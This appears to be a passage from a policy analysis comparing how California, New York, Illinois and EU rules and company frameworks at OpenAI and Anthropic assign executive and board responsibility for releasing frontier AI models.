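SB 53 does not require companies to have any particular post or specify who must approve a release, a framework or a change to a framework. It never mentions chief executives, and it mentions officers and directors only in its whistleblower provisions. It also has no equivalent of the EU Code's rule against releasing a model whose risks the company has not found acceptable. The Legislature found that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but no section makes due care a duty.

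SB 53 gets most of its force from requiring a large developer to "comply with" its own framework. A developer that breaks its framework breaks the law, and the state can seek a penalty from the company. As under the EU Code, a chief executive who skips an approval step in the framework puts the company in breach. But the company writes the framework, and one that requires only that "senior leadership" consider the test results would be hard to break. SB 53 therefore gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the passages on governance short and general.

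### Changing the framework and talking about it

Under California's law, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU Code gives companies only five business days, but the update goes to the AI Office and the public may see only a summary. In California, the developer must publish the framework itself, though it may redact parts for reasons such as trade secrets and security.

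Within the thirty days allowed for disclosing a change, a chief executive could approve a looser threshold on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and explain the new threshold nearly a month later. But the company must publish a transparency report by the time of release, summarizing its risk assessments, their results and the other steps it took under the framework. If the report gave the impression that the model had met the old threshold, it would probably be misleading.

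SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

This rule may matter more to chief executives than the rest of SB 53, because they make many of their companies' public statements about risk. If a chief executive read a safety team's finding that a model had crossed a threshold, then told reporters that the model had passed every test, the company would be unlikely to qualify for the good-faith exemption. The chief executive could have released the same model without breaking the rule by saying nothing public about the tests beyond an accurate summary in the transparency report. The rule limits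 what leaders can say about a release, and would affect the release itself only if the truth were too embarrassing to publish.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. No officer has to sign these summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law.

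### Staff reports to officers and directors

The one provision of SB 53 aimed at company leaders is in the Labor Code. It requires a large developer to have an internal process for anonymous reports from employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. An evaluator could use this process, but a salesperson who overheard the evaluator probably could not. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations.

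An employee may use the process if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the Act. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person.

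This gives an evaluator who finds something alarming a way to reach senior people. A middle manager could withhold an ordinary memo from the board, but can't lawfully withhold one of these reports. Directors also see the company's response, so they can tell whether management investigated the concern or dismissed it. If the report is about the chief executive, the other directors must still receive it.

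However, the channel is slow compared with the pace of major releases. If an employee reports a dangerous model just after one quarterly round, the model could go on sale before the next. A company may pass on urgent reports immediately but isn't required to.

SB 53 does not specify whether every director must receive the reports or whether one committee is enough. The company need not show a report to anyone accused in it, but the law doesn't expressly forbid the company to do so. An employee who accuses a founder might reasonably worry about that, since the founder could guess who wrote an anonymous report if only three people could have written it. SB 53 also gives directors no new power to stop a release, and company law determines what they must do once they are informed.

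SB 53 also protects employees with these safety responsibilities from retaliation for disclosures to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or "a person with authority over the covered employee". This could help a head of safety dismissed for warning the chief executive about a model, if he or she had reasonable cause to believe that the danger was specific and substantial. The EU Code's promise against retaliation is weaker in such a case because it concerns disclosures to the public and the authorities.

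The procedure favours the employee. Once an employee shows that retaliation contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can issue a temporary order during the case, and it must consider whether the dismissal would deter other employees from speaking up. These protections are the closest any of the three state laws comes to protecting a safety officer from the chief executive, but they cover giving a warning, not refusing to approve a release. A chief executive who wanted a more compliant head of safety could wait a few months and give a different reason for the dismissal, though the company might then have to prove that reason in court.

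### The signature that California gave up

SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a more demanding bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. SB 1047 passed both houses in August 2024. The version sent to the governor, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), had three provisions on senior people.

The developer had to follow its own safety protocol and put senior people in charge of making employees and contractors comply with it. These people would also monitor and report on how the company carried out the protocol. An outside auditor would assess each year whether the company had designated them and given them enough power. An auditor could have pointed out, for example, that the head of safety had no authority to delay a launch.

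The bill would also have required the company to send the Attorney General a yearly statement of compliance, signed by "the chief technology officer, or a more senior corporate officer". The statement had to assess how much harm the model could cause and how likely the safety protocol was to fail to prevent that harm, even if everyone followed it. It also had to describe how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the documents the officer had read and the tests done to support the statement.

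Under SB 1047, the officer could have signed the first compliance statement when the model was already on the market, because the company had 30 days to submit it after it began using the model outside testing or made it available. The bill also set no separate penalty for an officer who signed carelessly. But an officer who expected to sign would have had a good reason to ask questions before the release, because the company could not attribute the statement to a committee. The bill also banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or similar harm, so a senior officer would have had to sign a statement that the company complied with that ban.

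Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their use was. He then convened experts whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. A committee analysis by the California State Assembly called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and described its approach as "very light-touch", relying on transparency to hold developers accountable. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented the law as a way to build public trust while "continuing to spur innovation". The Legislature found that leading companies already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough.

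These reasons explain why California moved from regulating releases to regulating disclosure. They are a much weaker explanation for why the state dropped the signed statement, which is a kind of disclosure and would have fitted easily into a transparency law. The duty to designate senior personnel would also have added little work for companies, since most large developers presumably already have someone in charge of compliance.

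SB 53 keeps the quarterly reports to officers and directors from SB 1047, but in a narrower form. SB 1047 let contractors and employees with no safety role use the internal process, and it expressly counted corporate officers as employees for its whistleblower protections. SB 53 has no clause about officers, so a chief risk officer who relied on its protections might first have to show that he or she is an employee.

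### New York's short-lived duty

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025, brought back part of what California had dropped. *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), the copy in AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents, requires each large developer to have a safety and security protocol that must, among other things, "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance".

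This duty was less demanding than the one in SB 1047. The New York text did not set a minimum rank for these people, require them to sign anything or provide for an auditor to check how much authority they had. A company could have chosen its chief executive, who would then have been responsible both for launching models and for ensuring that launches complied with the law.

A stronger provision of the Act barred developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, caused in certain ways. Some releases would therefore have been unlawful even if the chief executive and the whole board had approved them, and the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop them.

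Hochul had signed the bill on the understanding that the legislature would soon change the law. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry, while the bill's sponsors wanted stronger rules.

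For a few months, descriptions of the law therefore differed from the law itself. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* noted that the agreed revisions were not yet part of the enacted text. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* already described the California-style version, under which developers publish plans and comply with them. The December text was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March, so New York's duty to designate senior personnel may formally have applied for about a week.

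The amendments repealed and replaced the whole article. The new text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows SB 53 closely. It requires a developer's framework to cover the same ten subjects, including internal governance practices in the same words, and gives the developer the same 30 days to publish and justify a material change. It is slightly stricter about the framework's contents, because a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. The new text drops the duty to designate senior personnel, the ban on unreasonably risky releases, and the Attorney General's express power to seek a court order under the Act.

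Hochul's complaint about specificity fits the ban on risky releases fairly well, since companies and regulators could argue for years about which risks are unreasonable. But it doesn't explain well why New York removed the duty to designate senior personnel, which was one of the plainest instructions in the December text, and replaced it with a vaguer requirement to describe "internal governance practices". New York more likely removed the duty to match California, which had no such requirement.

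*New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists the designation of senior compliance personnel among the original requirements. It also lists an annual outside audit and employee protections among the provisions the amendments removed, but the text Hochul signed in December contained neither, so both probably come from an earlier draft. The amended law requires no channel for staff to report to directors. This may make little practical difference while California's law is in force, because large developers with models in New York will usually have to maintain such a channel anyway.

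New York did add a requirement to name people. Before a large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, it must file a disclosure statement naming a main contact and two substitutes. The main contact is responsible for receiving questions from the authorities. The law does not require this person to be senior, to know much about the model or to have any authority over it, so a junior lawyer could fill the role.

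The statement must also list the company's owners. A privately held developer has to identify everyone with a beneficial interest of at least 5%, and a publicly traded one only those with at least 50%. This could help a regulator work out who controls a company whose founder holds a large stake, but only partly, because the list shows ownership and some shares carry many more votes than others.

### What New York's new office could add

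The amendments created an office within the New York Department of Financial Services to administer the law. According to Cooley, the department is an active regulator with experience of cyber-incident reporting. The office may adopt rules to implement the Act "as needed". It may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if it decides they would help safety and transparency. California gave its agency no comparable general power.

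The office could almost certainly make companies disclose more about their leaders. Disclosure statements must contain "all the information required by the office", so it could ask who approves releases, whether anyone can overrule that person and who the head of safety reports to. It could probably also require a senior officer to sign the statement, because the office prescribes the form for filing. Such a rule would partly restore SB 1047's signature requirement, but the officer would be vouching for the information in the filing, not for compliance with a ban on dangerous releases.

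It is doubtful whether the office could require companies to appoint a responsible officer. The legislature repealed an explicit duty to designate senior personnel in the same act that gave the office its powers, and a company challenging the rule in court would cite that repeal. The Act's examples of extra requirements, such as details of incidents and copies of frameworks, all concern information, which also suggests that the office can add only information requirements. In the rule's defense, one could argue that it would merely implement the requirement on internal governance practices, since it is hard to ensure anything if nobody is responsible for it.

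A rule giving a safety officer a veto over releases would go further. The office would need new legislation to make such a rule, because the amended Act contains no limit on releases for it to implement.

### Illinois and the outside audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' law firm memorandum, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Its disclosure statement and whistleblower rules apply from January 2027, and its duties to have a framework and an audit apply from January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

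Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, said through the Illinois Senate Democrats that the state should put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". The act repeats California's definitions and the ten subjects a framework must cover. Like New York's law, it requires a disclosure statement with three contacts. Like California's, it requires quarterly reports to officers and directors, with the same exception for anyone accused. It lacks California's special burden of proof and temporary court orders for employees who suffer retaliation, but Illinois's general Whistleblower Act still applies.

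Illinois adds an annual audit. A large developer must hire an independent third party that has experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may require it to read sensitive documents on the premises and take no copies.

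The Act limits the audit to the section on frameworks, transparency reports and related statements, although Levi and colleagues describe it as an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations. The duty to send staff reports to directors is in another section, so an auditor could give a company a clean report without checking whether its directors had received any complaints from staff.

The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including "its designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for implementation. This phrase comes almost word for word from California's bill SB 1047, which would also have required companies to designate such people. Illinois adopted the audit requirement without that duty.

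An Illinois auditor must examine whether anyone senior is in charge and how much power that person has, but the law does not expressly require the company to put anyone in charge. A company without a responsible officer would not be in breach for that reason alone, but it would have to publish a report that drew attention to the fact, which investors, journalists and regulators in other states could read. The report would also draw attention to a head of safety who had to obey the chief executive on every release. This could put real pressure on a company that cares about its reputation, and more than California or New York now applies on the same question. It would put little pressure on a chief executive who openly defends having the final say.

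The company receives the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Both may ask for access to the report, but the Act still lets the company redact it. SB 1047 would have given California's Attorney General the unredacted report on request.

The Act does not require anyone to give the report to the board. A general counsel or chief executive could receive the full version and show the directors only the summary, leaving them to read the public, redacted copy online. The Act also does not require the board to choose the auditor, whereas under the Three Lines Model the board would choose the head of internal audit. A well-run board would insist on receiving the full report and choosing the auditor. At a company whose chief executive dominates the board,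 managers could hire the auditor, receive the findings and decide which redactions to propose.

The table shows how the provisions on leaders, and two others that affect their power over releases, have changed from bill to bill.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as signed in 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designated senior personnel | Yes | No | Yes | No | No, but the auditor assesses them |
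| Yearly compliance statement signed by a senior officer | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Quarterly staff reports to officers and directors | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No | From 2028 |
| Ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

### Could federal law sweep these rules away?

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws on AI, and SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law if it does. President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. By March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, but as Cooley pointed out, the California and New York laws stand until Congress or the courts act. Illinois passed its law despite the administration's strong opposition.

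In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward a draft bill that would pre-empt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If Congress passed such a bill before 2028 and it covered the Illinois law, the first audits would have to wait until the three years ended. The staff reports to directors could survive if the final wording treated them as ordinary employment law rather than AI regulation.

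The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, but it would replace them with stronger federal controls. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that negotiators wanted AI companies to owe a duty of care and the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models. None of the three state laws gives anyone that power. Under the bill, chief executives would no longer face the state rules on frameworks and audits, but they might lose the final say over a release to a federal official.

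Illinois also lets a developer comply with designated federal rules instead of the Illinois Act. Its agency must designate any federal rules that are at least equivalent to the state's on incident reporting and outside audits. Because this test does not cover staff reports, a developer that chose the federal rules might no longer have to send those reports to its directors under Illinois law. California and New York allow a similar substitution only for incident reports.

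New York's amended law and the first part of Illinois's will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless Congress or a court intervenes first. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, written after the November midterm elections, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue for now but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard.

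## How have AI companies filled in the roles the law asks for?

For severe risks, OpenAI and Anthropic each have a document that explains how the company meets its legal duties and an older, voluntary safety policy that the company still updates. Both companies use the voluntary policy to describe who decides on a release. A company that departs from its legal document may breach California's SB 53 or the EU Code, but departing from its voluntary policy carries much less legal risk.

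### OpenAI's legal document

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. It applies parts of the company's voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, to specific legal duties. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its frontier AI framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the longer framework it must give the EU's AI Office. The longer version may assign roles that the summary leaves out.

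The document covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI has defined three capability tiers for each risk except manipulation, where its approach is still exploratory. In the top tier for cyberattacks, for example, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI tests whether a new model may have reached a higher tier and then makes "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If the remaining risk is too high, it does not deploy the model without further safeguards.

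OpenAI does not say in this document who makes that judgment or who approves the release. It says only that outside experts and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body with members from several departments, may advise on the decision.

The section on responsibility fits on one page and makes three assignments:

- OpenAI OpCo LLC, a US company, is responsible for complying with SB 53.
- OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of OpenAI's systemic-risk models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the Code.
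- The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited exercises systemic-risk oversight "for EU purposes".

For California's SB 53, OpenAI names a company but no board or officer. It describes its internal governance practices as managing risks across a model's life and conducting "ongoing legal and compliance reviews", and the law requires little more than this.

For the EU, the public text assigns only one of the Code's four responsibilities, risk oversight. It doesn't say who owns the risks, monitors them or provides assurance. The Head of Preparedness, Head of Safety Systems and Chief Compliance Officer could plausibly hold some of these roles, but the text mentions them only in a list of people who may propose changes to the framework.

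### Could the Irish board stop a release?

The board of OpenAI Ireland easily counts as a management body under the Code. It fits less well as the committee or independent body described in the safe harbour, because a subsidiary's full board is not a committee and its directors are hardly independent if the parent company chooses them. OpenAI may instead be relying on the basic text of Measure 8.1.

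OpenAI does not state who appoints the Irish directors. Under Ireland's Companies Act 2014, shareholders normally appoint a company's directors and can remove them by a simple majority vote. The Irish company's shareholder is presumably another OpenAI company. If so, the executives who run the group could probably replace an Irish board that opposed them.

Until that happened, the board could probably keep a model off the EU market. Irish law generally leaves the management of a company to its directors, and offering a model to customers is a management decision. The directors also owe their duties to the Irish company, not its parent. If a launch would make the Irish company break EU law, they would have a good legal reason to refuse it.

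The framework does not make such a refusal easy. It contains no step at which the Irish board votes on a model. OpenAI promises to present the board with any material changes to the framework, but does not mention giving it test results or a safety team's objections. The directors could ask for this information, but they would probably depend on the American company's staff to supply it.

The parent could also try to get around a refusal by replacing the directors or by making another group company the provider. The second option is possible because the AI Act lets a company outside the EU offer a model there through an authorised representative. Either move would be awkward to explain to the AI Office, and the second would require OpenAI to rewrite its framework.

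Even a successful refusal would cover only the EU. OpenAI could still release the model in the United States and use it internally. If the danger were a biological weapon, the refusal would do little to protect Europeans, since a pathogen made elsewhere could still reach them.

The Irish board is still of some use because it gives the AI Office a group of directors inside the EU whose own company must comply with the Code, so they have a reason to ask whether it does. But the board's power to stop a release comes from general company law, not OpenAI's framework, and the framework does not protect directors from dismissal if they use that power.

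### Who decides at OpenAI?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises leadership on whether safeguards are good enough for deployment, according to the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison of companies' frameworks with the EU Code. Leadership may accept or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and "may reverse a decision or mandate a revised course of action". OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on the process.

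This committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit parent, and OpenAI's agreements with state attorneys general also mention its role. Unlike the Irish board, it has an explicit power to reverse a release, but leadership can release a model without its prior approval. The release stands until the committee learns of it, disagrees and acts.

OpenAI does not mention this power in the legal document. It mentions the committee there only as one of two bodies, along with the Irish board, to which it will present material updates "for oversight".

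OpenAI doesn't say who approves updates to its framework, although the section on updates is headed "Update and approval process". Seven people or groups may propose an update, including the Safety Advisory Group, the general counsel and "executive leadership". The legal department oversees the process and decides which updates the framework needs. OpenAI then publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days, the same deadline as in SB 53.

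Going only by the public text, a chief executive could propose a looser risk tier, get the legal department's agreement and put the change into effect before either board had seen it. The full version held by the AI Office should make the approval procedure clearer, as the Code requires.

It is also unclear whether the reference to the Preparedness Framework makes that document enforceable. A regulator could argue that OpenAI made the appendix part of its legal framework by relying on it to explain who decides, and by writing that the two documents "together describe" its practices. OpenAI could answer that it only pointed readers to "additional detail" and expressly kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI's answer seems somewhat stronger, because it took care to give the two documents different purposes. It could have avoided the doubt by copying a few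 sentences from the appendix into the legal document.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. According to Anthropic, it describes how the company tests models against tiers of risk, applies safeguards, protects model weights (the files that make up a trained model) and responds to safety incidents. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, AI sabotage and loss of control, and Anthropic also listed harmful manipulation in a July 2026 overview. Anthropic uses the framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements".

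Anthropic has written that its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, "will remain our voluntary safety policy". Version 3.1 took effect on 2 April 2026, and Anthropic has updated the policy three times since. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, of 8 July 2026, as the latest.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.1, uses "catastrophic risk" to mean dangers such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", a much higher threshold than the definition in SB 53. Anthropic says it addresses other legal requirements in separate documents so that the voluntary policy can concentrate on the measures it considers most important.

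### The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's voluntary policy is more specific about who decides than OpenAI's legal document is. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models and explains why the company continues to develop and deploy them. Staff experts write the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The report and the colleagues' comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy.

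Under Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy*, these two people "make the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on the development or deployment plans that depend on it. They promptly share their decision, the report and the internal comments with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic.

Under version 2.2 of the policy, which applied in November 2025, the chief executive and the officer took their decisions to the board and the trust "before moving forward", according to the Future of Life Institute. The current policy requires notice only after approval, and the company does not have to wait for a response. Directors who disagree may have less time to act before a release, although the company is free to tell them sooner.

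The rule on notice also concerns Risk Reports, which do not accompany each new model. If Anthropic publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of the new model's risks. The policy does not expressly require anyone to send this analysis to the board.

The Responsible Scaling Officer may be able to veto a release the chief executive wants. "The CEO and RSO" make the determination together, and the officer's duties include "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions". The natural reading is that both must agree. OpenAI's legal document gives no individual officer a comparable power.

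However, the policy does not say what happens if the two disagree, or who appoints the officer and who can dismiss them. A chief executive with the power to replace the officer could probably overcome a refusal. The voluntary policy also doesn't bar the officer from running research or product development, so an officer who did might satisfy the policy but not the Code's safe harbour, which forbids the executive who monitors risk from doing either.

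The officer also receives staff reports that the company may have broken the policy. Staff can instead go to another executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The policy has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports of possible breaches, and the company must tell it promptly about any proven breach that creates a material safety risk.

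### When the board and the trust must approve

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer cannot decide alone to go ahead with a model if a "marginal risk analysis" "plays a major role" in the decision. The board and the trust must then both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Anthropic uses the term for an argument that its own model would add little to the danger. It might argue this if a new model could help amateurs make a dangerous pathogen but competitors already sold similar models with weaker safeguards.

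Either body can then stop the plan by withholding its approval, which gives people outside management a real veto. The veto applies when the company makes the argument that a company in a race is most tempted to make, that a competitor is less careful. A chief executive can nearly always point to such a competitor.

The policy does not specify who judges whether the argument plays a major role. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", so the decision may fall to one of the two people whose power the rule limits. Managers could also write a report that relies mainly on the strength of the safeguards and mentions competitors only as a supporting point. They would have to expect objections, because the unredacted report goes to the board, the trust and at least 200 employees.

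The rule also doesn't cover releases that the company justifies by their benefits. In a Risk Report, Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. If the chief executive and the officer concluded that the benefits to medical research justified a serious risk, without relying on what competitors were doing, the policy would not require the board's approval.

The value of approval also depends on how free the board and the trust are to refuse it. Anthropic states that the trust can elect directors and will over time appoint a majority of the board. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's October 2026 stock market filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic through a special share. Together with the employees, they can overrule the trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the chief executive,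 Dario Amodei, as a co-founder. He would apparently need the support of other founders and employees to overrule the trust, so overruling it would be harder than overruling a single officer.

The trust has gained some influence in other ways. Since version 3.2, of 29 April 2026, it can request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval to choose reviewers. The company must also brief the trust regularly on model training, test results and safeguards. Outside reviewers can publish their disagreements, but they can't stop a release.

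### Which promises can a regulator enforce?

Anthropic's promises divide roughly as follows.

**In the Frontier Compliance Framework**, which SB 53 requires the company to follow:

- how it tests models against tiers of risk;
- which safeguards it applies;
- how it protects model weights;
- how it responds to safety incidents.

**In the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy**:

- the post of Responsible Scaling Officer;
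- final approval by the chief executive and that officer;
- approval by the board and the trust when the case depends on competitors' risks;
- regular Risk Reports, some of them with outside review;
- a review about once a year, by a third party, of whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures;
- delays to development or deployment in certain circumstances, for example if Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained;
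- board approval, in consultation with the trust, for changes to the policy.

The division may be less clear than this. SB 53 requires the compliance framework to cover internal governance and the use of test results in deployment decisions. Any promise the framework repeats from the voluntary policy becomes enforceable. In its public summaries of the framework, however, Anthropic names no officer or body responsible for it.

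The law also partly backs some voluntary promises. If Anthropic stopped giving its board quarterly updates on staff complaints, SB 53 would probably still require it to send many of the same complaints to its directors. If Anthropic stopped asking its board to approve certain Risk Reports but was still telling the public long afterward that the board approved them, California could have a case under the law's ban on misleading statements. A single broken promise would be harder to pursue, because breaking a promise does not prove that it was misleading when Anthropic made it.

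A company can also change a voluntary policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, of February 2026, replaced this approach with one that separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

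Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected some people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The warning makes the change fairer to readers, but it also means the original promise to pause was weaker than it sounded.

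Anthropic could have dropped the promise even if it had been in the compliance framework. SB 53 lets a company change its framework as long as it explains why, and Anthropic published its reasons anyway. When Anthropic released the compliance framework, it wrote that the law ensures companies cannot abandon their commitments "quietly", which is accurate, but they can still do so openly.

There is a reasonable case for keeping some promises voluntary, because companies would set easier goals if a regulator could penalise every failure to meet an ambitious one. Anthropic's voluntary policy includes plans for unusually strong security that might not work, and a company should be able to announce such plans without making them legal duties. The argument is much weaker for rules about who decides, because a company can easily follow a rule that two named officers must approve a release. OpenAI's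 different definitions of risk also don't explain why its legal document leaves out the committee's power to reverse a decision.

Anthropic's newest promises are in neither document. In November 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to that of employees. He described this and other voluntary actions as first steps that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time". Until it does, keeping these promises is largely up to Amodei, the chief executive who announced them.

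### Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral

The Future of Life Institute's comparison, as of November 2025, also covers Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, but not Microsoft or Mistral. METR counted Microsoft among the twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025. Microsoft's framework dates from February 2025, before the final EU Code. Under it, the executives in charge of the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates, decide on deployment. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes Mistral among the companies that had promised a framework but not published one.

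| Company | Risk oversight | Risk ownership | Support and monitoring | Assurance | Who approves release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils | Nobody identified | AGI Safety Council reviews how staff carry out the framework | No formal audit role | Internal councils approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold |
| xAI | Nobody identified | Designated "risk owners" | Nobody identified | None mentioned | Not defined |
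| Meta | A leadership team, members not named | Nobody identified | Unclear | None mentioned | The same leadership team |
| Microsoft | The board, under general company procedures | Not assigned in the Code's terms | Not assigned in the Code's terms | Internal audit, under general company procedures | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates |
| Mistral | No public framework | No public framework | No public framework | No public framework | No public framework |

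At Google DeepMind, the same councils may approve the response to a dangerous capability and then oversee how well it works. The Future of Life Institute took this from version 2.0 of the company's framework, but version 3.0 had come out in September 2025, so the arrangement may already have been out of date. Meta's leadership team likewise makes release decisions and oversees them. Because Meta did not sign the EU Code, it does not have to assign the four responsibilities.

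xAI's framework left the most open. It did not explain how the company decides on deployment, and it stated that the benefits of a release may outweigh risks that a particular benchmark reveals. As a signatory of the Code's safety chapter, xAI would now have to justify to the AI Office any decision to release a model despite a bad test result.

Mistral's row is blank, but the AI Office may know who is responsible there even though the company's customers do not. Mistral signed the Code, which requires it to give the Office a framework allocating all four responsibilities if it has a model with systemic risk.

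### What has changed since November 2025?

A month after the comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported that companies' practices fell short of the EU Code's standard. Its reviewers found that companies still did not meet basic requirements, including independent oversight. The index predates OpenAI's legal document and the start of the AI Office's enforcement powers.

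The OpenAI framework the institute examined named no overseer for the EU, but the company has since given that role to a subsidiary's board. This makes it clearer who should answer the AI Office's questions, but a subsidiary's board is not obviously the independent oversight the reviewers wanted. Anthropic's board and trust now have to approve one kind of decision, and the trust has more say over outside reviews, but in other cases management no longer has to inform them before going ahead.

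In November 2025, the frameworks of Google DeepMind and Meta mentioned no internal channel for safety concerns and no protection against retaliation. SB 53's rules on staff reports and retaliation now bind large developers whether or not their frameworks cover either subject.

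## Who is penalised when an AI company breaks these rules?

The company pays in nearly every case. The EU's AI Act and the state laws on frontier AI penalise developers, but set no penalties for a director or officer who approved a dangerous release or ignored a safety team's findings. Executives are more exposed under older laws on deception, negligence and nuisance, which apply to people as well as companies.

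### What the European Commission can do

The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to €15 million or 3% of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). Under the AI Act, this maximum applies to a provider that breaks its duties intentionally or negligently, gives the Commission misleading information, refuses it access to a model or fails to take a measure it has requested. When the Commission sets the amount, it must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and what the provider promised under the Code of Practice.

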